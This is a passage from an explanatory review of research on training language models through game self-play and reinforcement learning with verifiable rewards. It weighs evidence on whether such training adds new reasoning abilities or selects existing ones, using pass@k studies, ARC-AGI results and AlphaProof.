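Here φ runs from 0 for reasoning tied to the particular game to 1 for abstract reasoning, and ψ runs from −1 for reasoning that repeats itself to 1 for reasoning that deepens and adapts from turn to turn. If A is 0.8 after a win, abstract reasoning that develops well counts as 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0, while game-specific reasoning that repeats itself counts as −0.2.

Oddly, when a game is lost, the formula makes training discourage abstract reasoning, the better kind, more strongly than game-specific reasoning. If A is −1.2, the abstract reasoning counts as −1.2 + 0.2 = −1.0 and the game-specific reasoning as −0.2. The method still seems to have had the intended effect on style, since five human raters gave its reasoning 4.06 out of 5 for abstraction, compared with 3.24 for SPIRAL and 2.48 for the base model.

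Feng and colleagues report that the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition doubled from 10% to 20%, or from three correct answers to six out of 30. On AMC-23, the base model scored 50%, their own run of SPIRAL 45% and Stratagem 60%. Liu and colleagues had reported 42.4% for the same base model and 61.6% after SPIRAL, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. The two teams therefore disagree about whether SPIRAL helps on this test. AMC-23 has only 40 problems, and chance can easily move a score by 8 points when each is attempted once, so the average over 32 attempts deserves more weight. Stratagem's reward also includes the judgement of a much larger model, so its gains would not show what self-play can do alone.

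### From three games to 336 variants

Both teams were limited to three games written by people. Li and colleagues used GPT-5 to write more. They built three templates, one each for placing pieces on a grid, betting on cards and trading resources, with fixed code for the rewards and for what each player can see. GPT-5 wrote the rules for a new game, then the code for checking which moves were legal and who had won. In one of the card games, the winning hand is the one whose ranks have the higher exclusive-or, the operation used to calculate the nim-sum.

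Generated code can run without errors and still implement the wrong game. Li and colleagues therefore had a second model write its own program from the written rules, without seeing the first program, and rejected a game if the two programs ever gave different results. To test their checks, they planted errors in the three original games. Only this comparison caught code that declared the loser to be the winner. They also read the code for ten accepted games themselves and found that eight matched their rules exactly and two had small deviations.

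The process added 26 games to the original three, making 29 families. These families had 336 variants, of which 86 changed the rules, 77 changed the size and 173 changed how the text displays the game.

Training had two stages. In the first, a teacher model, Qwen3-32B, generated text by playing the games against itself, and a smaller model learned to imitate its reasoning and moves. The teacher did not learn from these games. In the second stage, the smaller model learned from its own self-play.

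The second stage needed a different baseline, because a running average for each variant is unreliable when a training run visits most variants only a few times. The method used, CRAB, plays each chosen variant five times per step. The baseline for each game is halfway between the average result of the other four games from the same seat and a prediction based on the variant's rules, its size and the seat. For example, if the other four games were three wins and a loss, averaging 0.5, and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3 and a win counts as 0.7. CRAB also subtracts an estimate of how favourable the position already was at each move.

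The table shows average scores on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic, and spatial reasoning and tracking. The middle three columns show scores after training to imitate the same teacher on equal amounts of text. The non-game text consisted of the teacher's correct solutions to logic, spatial and mathematics problems.

| Model | Before | Non-game problems | SPIRAL's three games | GameSmith's games | GameSmith's games, then own self-play |
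|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Qwen3-4B-Base gained 19.4 points, 17.0 from imitating the teacher and 2.4 from its own self-play. Imitation also accounts for at least 84% of the gain in each of the other three models. Most of the imitation gain did not depend on games, since imitating the teacher's solutions to ordinary problems raised the same Qwen model's score by 15.3 points. Mistral-Nemo clearly gained more from the ordinary problems than from either set of games.

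The gain from the model's own self-play is probably real, though small. Li and colleagues report the self-play score at a selected checkpoint and the imitation score at the end of training, which favours self-play somewhat. But Qwen3-4B-Base stayed above its starting score at every checkpoint they tested. About 1.5 points of the 2.4-point gain came from the three logic tests. When they trained with SPIRAL's baseline on the same games, the score reached only 62.7 and was below its starting point for most of the run, so the benefit depends heavily on the details of the algorithm.

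The comparison is also incomplete, because the model trained on ordinary problems had no second stage. Li and colleagues consider the annotated problems of no further use at that stage because they cannot be used for self-play. However, the problems have known answers, so they could be used for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. A fair test would compare self-play on games with RLVR on those problems, starting from equally good models.

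Using more families of games did help. With the number of games played held constant, imitation gave an average of 59.1 with 4 families and 63.5 with 23, and the largest gain was from 4 families to 8. Each figure is an average over three random selections of families. Which families are used also matters, since four random ones did slightly worse than SPIRAL's three. This fits with Li and Webb's finding that varied data led small transformers to learn abstract patterns, although here the varied games were a teacher's, not the student's own.

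The benefit of more game families extended to skills the games do not obviously practise. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 6.1 points higher in mathematics but 2.1 points lower in logic when trained on GameSmith's games than when trained on SPIRAL's three. Li and colleagues suggest that the new card and trading games contain more arithmetic than the old ones, with hands scored by sums, remainders and bonuses. If so, part of the transfer to mathematics comes from practising mathematics in the games.

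### Why the gains level off

Liu and colleagues found that gains began to flatten after extended training. Draws may be one reason. Two competent Tic-Tac-Toe players always draw, and if every game gives both sides 0, the results no longer distinguish good moves from bad ones. When Li and colleagues trained four models on SPIRAL's three games, the share of draws rose from 7–13% in the first 20 steps to 25–31% in the last 20. When they used CRAB with their larger collection of games, the share ended at 5–14%.

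Draws cannot be the whole explanation, because self-play on the larger collection still added only 0.3 to 2.8 points. The improvement in play was also modest. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 54 variants held out from training, against an instruction-tuned model of the same size. Qwen3-4B-Base won 39.7% of short series after imitating the teacher and 42.5% after its own self-play. With 702 series, chance could explain that difference. If the model learned little more about the games during self-play, it had little new strategy to transfer.

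More games of the same kinds do not seem to help much either. With all 29 families, the average after imitation rose from 57.0 to 62.3 as the number of games increased to about 1,000, then stayed flat. Go is deep enough that AlphaGo Zero kept improving over 29 million games, and its search kept producing better moves to learn from. A model that plays small games without search soon runs out of new strategies to discover and better moves to learn from.

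A model that sets its own problems can similarly run out of new ones. Absolute Zero's interpreter can check any number of programs, but only those the proposer writes. A proposer that keeps varying a few ideas would resemble self-play on three games, and the results on game families suggest that the range of ideas is what matters.

Another weakness of R-Zero's method is that the solver's most common answer may be wrong. Suppose the solver gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the right answer the other 40%. Out of nine attempts, the wrong answer will be in the majority about 73% of the time, and training will then reinforce it. The method works when the solver is usually right but inconsistent. This becomes less likely as the proposer moves on to harder questions, so the training signal gets worse just when the model needs new information. An interpreter or a game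 engine avoids this problem because its result does not depend on how often the model gives an answer.

### Strategy, format or existing knowledge?

After SPIRAL's self-play, Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MMLU-Pro, which includes questions on biology and law, rose from 47.2% to 58.5%. The games contain neither subject, so they cannot have taught the model the facts it needed. It must have become better at using facts it already had, or at presenting its answers in a form the test accepts.

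Li and colleagues tested the second possibility by removing the teacher's reasoning from the GameSmith data and training models on the final moves alone. The average for Qwen3-4B-Base fell from 45.5 before training to 28.8 after it. The results for individual tests are more mixed, so the lower average may not rule out answer format as an explanation.

| Test | Before | Moves without reasoning | Moves with reasoning |
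|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 63.2 | 21.1 | 79.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 52.2 | 31.9 | 61.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.6 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 51.1 | 64.0 | 95.4 |
| Logical deduction, five objects | 38.4 | 46.5 | 83.4 |

On the last three tests, a model that had learned to answer without reasoning first did better than the base model, which was free to reason. The base model was probably losing marks there for reasons other than ability, such as rambling or failing to give a clear final answer. Fixing such faults could explain most of the small gain on GPQA-Diamond, but not the much larger gains in logical deduction and mathematics, where the reasoning clearly mattered. The teacher's reasoning about ordinary problems was nearly as useful in those two areas, however, so the model may have learned how to reason in an orderly way to a conclusion more than anything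 about strategy.

SPIRAL's base model had similar trouble in the games themselves. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, it won 17.5% of its Tic-Tac-Toe games, while a player choosing moves at random won 24.5%. Its first self-play games lasted 1.7 moves on average, although Tic-Tac-Toe takes at least five, so many must have ended early, presumably because of illegal or unreadable moves. Early in training, the easiest way to win was therefore to give a valid answer. Averaged over six games, the base model's win rate against Gemini was 18.7% before self-play and 59.5% after self-play on all three training games. An instruction-tuned model that had ordinary further training instead of this self-play did almost as well, winning 57.6%.

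Longer reasoning does not seem to explain the improvement, since the model wrote about 4,000 tokens per move before training, 1,600 after 128 steps and 2,000 at the end. Learning to finish its reasoning may have helped it more.

As direct evidence that strategies transfer, Liu and colleagues report how often GPT-4.1 found the same patterns of reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, and calculation of expected values in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions. They call these figures rates of transfer, but the figures only show that the same pattern is common in both places. Working through cases is a standard technique in mathematics that the model would have met many times in pretraining. Self-play may have made the model use the technique more often, which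 is useful but different from learning it in poker.

A sharper test would be to leave self-play unchanged but decide each winner by tossing a coin, which would make the reward uninformative. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report such a run. Earlier work had suggested that even spurious rewards can raise a model's scores by strengthening habits it already has. Liu and colleagues cite this work and respond with a run against an opponent that moved at random, in which performance collapsed. That shows that not all practice helps, but the result of each game still depended on how well the model played, so the run did not test random rewards.

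Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base by RLVR on about 12,000 mathematics problems, which raised its average on the eight tests from 34.0 to 46.0, slightly more than the games had. Self-play after RLVR brought it to about 48. The two methods gained 12.0 and 10.5 points separately but only about 14 together, compared with 22.5 if the gains had been independent. Some of the shortfall may arise because the remaining problems are harder. Still, practice at mathematics gave this model most of the same benefit as the games, as one would expect if both mainly made it more reliable at things it could already do.

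## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or select existing ones?

If reinforcement learning mainly makes a language model more reliable, the base model should already be able to solve the same problems, only less often. Researchers test this by giving the base model many attempts at each problem and comparing its results with those of the RLVR-trained model.

### Many attempts at each problem

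Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem is independently correct with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large k also counts problems that the model solves only occasionally.

Scores based on exactly k answers per problem are noisy. Researchers usually draw a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and average this estimate over all problems:

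1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. Suppose 2 of 10 answers are correct and k is 3. Of the 120 possible choices, 56 contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages out to the true value. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the earlier formula would give 49%, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

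The choice of k can change which model scores higher. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt, and after training it always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. At k = 1, the base model scores 2% and the trained model 50%. The base model overtakes at k = 35, and at k = 256 it scores about 99.4%, while the trained model still scores 50%.

When k is large, a model can also succeed by luck. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find a problem's right answer within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time, and within 8,192 attempts almost every time. Programming problems are a safer test because a solution has to pass a set of checks.

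### The evidence for selection

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for mathematics, programming and questions about images, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. The RLVR models did better at k = 1, but the base models usually overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

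The table shows results from one training run of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 mathematics problems. The new problems are 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
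| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, the model kept improving on the problems it trained on but gained little on new ones, while pass@256 fell on both. Part of the fall may therefore come from training too long on the same problems. Yue and colleagues compared six RLVR algorithms on MATH500, a standard test, and all six ended above the base model at k = 256, but only by about a point or less. These results suggest that RLVR adds little, but they are weaker evidence that it always narrows what a model can solve.

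The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the RLVR model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the RLVR model solved 20, and the starting model solved 19 of the same problems. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model solved 25 of these and reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them.

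They also measured how probable the RLVR model's answers were under the base model, and found them as probable as the answers the base model tends to give. This measurement covered only two problems. In *distillation*, a model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one. A distilled model scored well above the base model at every k, so the test can detect an expansion.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining models' internal representations. RLVR changed the distribution of the models' outputs but not how they represented errors in arithmetic reasoning. This finding might not hold for other kinds of reasoning.

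### Problems gained and lost

The total number of problems a model can solve can fall even if training lets it solve some new ones, because it may lose more than it gains. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore compared models question by question. They mainly studied ProRL, a method that trains a small model for an unusually long time with measures to keep its answers varied. ProRL's developers had presented it as expanding what a model can reason about, and four of them also co-wrote this less favourable study.

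The starting model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning. The table compares its results with ProRL's on five puzzle tasks. Graph colouring means giving each point in a network a colour so that no two linked points match.

| Task | Starting model, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Largest number of attempts | Starting model, all attempts | ProRL, all attempts |
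|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Dice problems | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Boxnet (planning) | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

On Boxnet, ProRL kept a clear lead however many attempts the starting model had, but on counting legs it lost ground. Over 3,404 questions from a range of tests, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the starting model never solved and lost 175 that the starting model had solved. Two runs of the same model would also solve slightly different questions, but the gains and losses should be about equal, so chance does not explain 175 losses against 48 gains. Chance could explain the smaller imbalance in one of the larger models, which has 14 billion parameters and gained 16 questions and lost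 23.

Luck may explain part of the losses on questions with short numerical answers. On AIME 2024, the starting model reached 93.3% with 8,192 attempts and the first version of ProRL reached 83.3%. Random guessing with the same number of attempts would score higher than either. Wu and colleagues found that RLVR made final answers less varied in every model they measured. A model that spreads its guesses over more numbers will hit the right one by accident more often, even if it reasons no better. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that rare false successes can matter when a model makes so many attempts.

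Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the same dataset in two ways, by imitating worked solutions and by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). With 256 attempts per problem on the Minerva benchmark, the imitation-trained model solved 28 problems that the original model did not, and failed 18 that the original had solved. The RLVR model gained 12 and lost 34. With a single attempt, however, RLVR scored 40.8% and imitation 36.0%.

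### Absolute Zero under the same test

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, applied this analysis to Absolute Zero, in which a model sets itself programming problems and solves them. They tested versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters on two programming benchmarks and AIME. The trained models did better at small k and the base models at large k, much as Yue and colleagues found.

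However, the drop at large k was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues suggest that Absolute Zero preserves more of the base model's range than ordinary RLVR, perhaps because its problems are more varied. They still conclude that the base model limits what Absolute Zero can solve. The scores alone don't establish this, since they are compatible with a small loss, no change or a small gain. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on a theoretical argument from the first version of Wu and colleagues' paper.

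### What does the support argument rule out?

The argument concerns the support of the model's output distribution, meaning the set of answers to which the model gives a probability above zero. In a simplified form, training on a model's own answers changes the probability of an answer y to a problem x from π(y | x) to

π(y | x) · w(y, x) / Z(x).

The weight w is large for answers that earned a high reward, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. If an answer's old probability is zero, its new probability is zero whatever the weight, so this kind of training can never produce an answer outside the base model's support.

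The theorem is correct but excludes almost nothing. A language model's last stage, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities that are always above zero, so every possible text is in the model's support. Wu and colleagues say so in the revised version of their paper. The theorem also implies little about learning, as Go shows. A player who picks legal moves at random could produce any game that AlphaGo Zero ever played, though with 250 legal moves to choose from at each turn, the probability of a particular sequence of 200 moves is about one in 10^480. AlphaGo Zero's play was therefore in the support of random play from the beginning, but nobody would say that a random player already had AlphaGo Zero's ability.

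To be useful, the claim that reinforcement learning only selects existing abilities must be about what sampling can find in practice. In Chae and colleagues' version, a single training step can multiply the total probability of very rare answers by at most a constant factor. They infer that this probability stays negligible, but small increases compound. If each step could multiply it by up to 1.1, a probability of one in a million could grow to about 1.4% in 100 steps.

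Such growth can happen on problems with many steps. The table assumes that every step must be right, that the steps are independent, and that training raises each step's success rate from 50% to 95%.

| Steps in the problem | Before, one attempt | Before, 256 attempts | Before, 8,192 attempts | After, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 22% | over 99.9% | 60% |
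| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.8% | 36% |

Before training, the model solves a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts, so even thousands of attempts would probably all fail. Afterwards, it solves the problem in about one attempt out of three, although it has learned no new kind of step. Whether to call this a new ability is partly a choice of words, but a user can now get an answer that was practically unobtainable before. The model cannot learn this from 20-step problems alone, because it would almost never receive a reward, so it has to improve first on shorter problems that use the same steps.

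The support argument also fails to explain why models lose the ability to solve some problems. Wu and colleagues analyse an ideal form of RLVR that increases the reward while changing the model as little as possible. This update multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a constant. If the constant is 1,000, a success rate of 0.1% becomes 50%. Such an update cannot lower pass@k for any k.

When real training makes a model lose the ability to solve some problems, the cause must therefore be something that the ideal form leaves out. A real network uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update that helps with one can harm another. It also learns from only a few answers to each problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes that training can commit the model to the wrong approach when those few answers misrepresent its chances of success.

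### Combining known skills

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested the idea about steps directly. They invented problems based on four algebraic systems, including one that combines strings of letters by adding their places in the alphabet, counting A as 0. For example, ACZ combined with BBC gives BDB, with Z plus C wrapping around the alphabet to B. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with RLVR on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five operations.

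Wang and colleagues count a chain as solvable if a model succeeds in at least 12.5% of attempts. Among the chains that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable afterwards, with an average success rate of about 60%. The product of the success rates for the separate steps predicted success on whole chains well, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96. Some Llama and Gemma models got worse at operations they had already mastered.

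These models clearly became able to do something useful that they had not done in 128 attempts, but 128 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. In Wang and colleagues' illustration, a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole chain 0.24% of the time. Given 1,024 attempts, it would have about a 92% chance of solving the chain at least once. The same improvement could therefore count as a new ability in a test with 128 attempts and as selection of an existing one in a test with 1,024.

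Wang and colleagues' models could evidently already carry a result from one step to the next. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach this skill, using functions that change strings of letters. If g writes a string twice and f reverses it, then f(g(ab)) is "baba". Yuan and colleagues conclude that models that have already learned the separate functions can learn to combine them through reinforcement learning, and they count this as a new skill.

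*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses the same 24 functions and tests models on combinations that appear in neither the supervised training nor the reinforcement learning. The prompts name the functions without defining them, so the model has to remember what each one does. According to the paper, reinforcement learning significantly improves performance on unfamiliar combinations of familiar steps, whereas supervised training often limits a model to the patterns it has seen. The test involves the milder kind of support shift, in which all the parts are familiar.

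*Select and Improve* (2026) found a limit to this. Its models learned two kinds of calculation from worked examples, then practised chains of three to five calculations by reinforcement learning. Practice improved performance on these chains when the worked examples had included some two-part chains, but not when they had included only separate problems, even though the models could do each part. The paper describes this result as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' finding.

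Both results could be right if the models differed in how often they combined skills correctly before reinforcement learning began. A model already trained on many nested expressions may sometimes combine skills correctly, and reinforcement learning can then reward those attempts. A model trained only on separate problems may never produce a correct attempt to reward.

### When the pretraining data are known

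These disagreements are hard to settle with ordinary language models because outsiders don't know which combinations appeared in pretraining. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) therefore pretrained their own 100-million-parameter models on generated arithmetic problems about settings such as zoos and schools. They counted a problem as solved only if both the intermediate steps and the answer were correct, which greatly reduces the role of luck.

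The pretraining problems had 2 to 10 operations. On new problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which matches Yue and colleagues' findings. But when Zhang and colleagues applied it to problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, pass@128 improved both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20. The base model had almost never solved the 15-to-20-operation problems, and neither training stage included them, so the improvement on them is extrapolation. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42%. The gains disappeared when the practice problems were too easy or much too hard.

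A second experiment varied the models' exposure to a particular setting during pretraining, always through problems with only two operations. Reinforcement learning then used problems of 2 to 20 operations, half of them in that setting. Models with no exposure or 0.1% exposure did not learn to reason in the new setting, but those with 1% did, even on the hardest problems. The threshold probably depends on the task and model size, but the result suggests that a small amount of exposure during pretraining can determine whether reinforcement learning works.

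This would explain much of the disagreement. Standard mathematics and programming tests resemble a lot of pretraining text, so they leave less room for new solutions than the invented tasks do. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that RLVR can expand a model's range even on standard kinds of problem. Under ordinary training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in 256 attempts, but lost the ability to solve others. When training used only problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both difficult tests. Training on easier problems tended to lower it.

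These experiments are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than select existing abilities. Selection still seems to be the larger effect in the openly available models compared on standard tests. The largest base model in Yue and colleagues' study has 32 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues counted gained and lost problems only in models with up to 14 billion. Developers generally keep the base models behind their strongest systems private, so outsiders cannot run the same comparison on them.

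### Why AlphaZero could start from random play

In Go, even random play produces a winner to learn from, and players choose only among legal moves. But if an untrained language model chooses at random among 50,000 tokens at each step, the probability that it writes a particular ten-token answer is about one in 10^47. Many wordings of the answer may be acceptable, but nowhere near enough to make a reward likely.

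The algorithm GRPO, which most of these studies use, shows why this stops learning. It samples a group of answers to one problem and gives each answer i the score

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

where r_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With one correct answer out of eight, the correct one scores about 2.65 and the others about −0.38, so training makes the correct one more probable. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the problem teaches the model nothing. With a success rate of 2%, about 15% of groups contain a correct answer. With a success rate of one in a million, only one group in 125,000 does.

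Pretraining makes rewards frequent enough for learning to start. Yue and colleagues argue that pretraining also limits the model, because it mostly samples the kinds of reasoning it learned from text, and attempts that depart from them usually turn into nonsense and receive no reward. AlphaZero's tree search eases this problem in games by finding better moves for the network to imitate, whereas ordinary RLVR can reinforce only answers the model wrote itself.

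The important difference between tasks is how often early attempts earn a reward. They rarely do in language tasks or in some games, such as Generals.io. Moving gradually from easier problems to harder ones worked in Generals.io, and language-model training can use the same method. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such a curriculum can take a model beyond the limits of its base model. The method still requires problems that the model can sometimes solve and that lead on to the ones it cannot.

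## What do new tasks and open problems show about the strongest models?

Nobody outside the laboratories can compare the strongest models with their base models, so the evidence about how they generalise comes mostly from tests of the finished systems. A high score on such a test can have explanations other than generalisation. The model may recall answers from its training data, or the items may be new but the task familiar, like a new sum for a model that has practised arithmetic. A developer can also keep every test item out of training but train the model on thousands of close imitations. Good evidence of generalisation therefore requires unseen items, a kind of task the model has not practised, and no training on imitations of the test.

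Test designers can keep models from seeing the test items in training by keeping the items secret or by choosing problems that nobody has solved. They can't rule out that a model was trained on imitations of those items, because developers don't disclose their training data. Developers have had little time to train for a new kind of test when its first scores come out, so those scores are especially informative.

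### Puzzles with a new rule each time

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling in each closed shape. The solver has to apply that rule to another grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores stayed below 20% until 2024, when a competition offered $600,000 for passing 85%. The highest score was 55.5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used far more computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, so only the rules in the test were new to it, not the format.

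ARC-AGI-2 has the same format, but its rules combine several steps. In the 2025 competition, which limits computing power, the winning entry scored 24% at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests. Commercial models without those limits have since done much better. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the year's most successful approach as a refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution, gets feedback on it and revises it. For instance, a program can apply a guessed rule to the example input grids and check where the results differ from the given outputs, so the examples act as a small verifier. Some competitive entries had only 7 million parameters and no pretraining, which suggests that adapting to each puzzle helps at least as much as broad knowledge.

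Four leading laboratories reported ARC-AGI scores for their models in 2025, so they had good reason to train for the test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the test's third version, warns that models can overfit to even carefully built sets of fixed puzzles once training data target them.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. People can solve every game. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so a model gets little credit for finishing a level by trying everything. To set the human baseline, the organisers tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles.

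When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, by the scoring that the organisers revised in April. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes the state of the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game.

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. This harness is the same for every company's models, so it allows a fair comparison. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the developer designed for its own model. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the conversation when it becomes too long. The table gives Astra's scores at each reasoning-effort setting.

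| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning made a large difference only when the model lacked the developer's memory features, and even then it did better with no reasoning than with a little. Astra could evidently work out nearly all the games, but it often failed to write down what it would need later. The 62.7% score therefore measures note-taking as well as learning the rules. People playing the games keep their memories from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to the human test. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks a future general intelligence should be able to succeed with the Standard harness.

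Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%. OpenAI had already complained in July about the harness's effect on Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game where no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level, Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. The very low scores in March may therefore have understated what models could do, but nothing suggests that a lack of memory was all that kept them from solving most of the games.

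Before the release, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games the systems could solve. On 96% of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median for people who completed the level. On average, it needed about half as many. These results used the Provider Adapter harness and count only experience within the game, not the enormous amount of training beforehand.

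In its notes, Astra developed a compact notation for objects, rules and plans. One line, for example, recorded that one mechanism should extend to length 3 and another retract to length 2. In another set-up, where it could write and run programs, Astra wrote a route finder for the maze game, added the combat rules and a model of the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. It built this simulator from its own observations, whereas self-play needs someone to supply an exact one. This was possible partly because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world, as ARC Prize acknowledges.

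The test games are unpublished and each has its own rules, so Astra's result is strong evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar game quickly, but weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar kinds of task. Astra came out about six months after the test, and in that time a developer could have generated thousands of similar games. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company did this. If it did, Astra's success would resemble that of the agents trained in XLand, which did well on new combinations of the elements in their training tasks.

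### A proof checker in place of the rules

Open problems in mathematics are another kind of new task, because nobody knows their answers. Mathematics also has something close to the rules of a game, because people or machines can write a proof in the programming language Lean so explicitly that a computer can check every step.

Silver and Sutton cite DeepMind's theorem-proving program AlphaProof as a success for learning from experience. It is the nearest mathematical counterpart of self-play. A position in its "game" is a list of the statements it still has to prove, and a move is a proof step, such as starting an induction on n. The proof assistant Lean rejects the step if it is invalid and otherwise returns the statements that remain. As in AlphaZero, a network guides a tree search and learns from the search's results.

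AlphaProof has no opponent to keep the difficulty at the right level, so it needs a large supply of problems. DeepMind used a language model to translate ordinary mathematics problems into millions of formal statements. The translations did not have to be faithful, because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem, and Lean checks the result either way.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates variants of the problem and trains on them before it tries again. Suppose the task is to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. An easier variant might ask only for divisibility by 3, and a harder one might ask for a proof that n⁵ − n is divisible by 30. Another might claim that n³ − n is always divisible by 12, which is false because 2³ − 2 = 6. Training on the first two variants rewards writing the expression as a product that includes n −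 1, n and n + 1, a step that also solves the original problem.

With this method, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest in the competition, but it needed days of computation. Training on variants of a problem moves the training distribution towards that problem, so the network faces a smaller shift by the time it solves the problem than it did at the start. AlphaProof's results are therefore good evidence of what a system can do when it keeps training, much like AlphaZero learning a new game, but weaker evidence of how far a fixed network generalises. The method also depends on variants that are both solvable and useful, which may be hard to find for a problem that needs an entirely new idea.

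### Sixty-eight problems from Erdős

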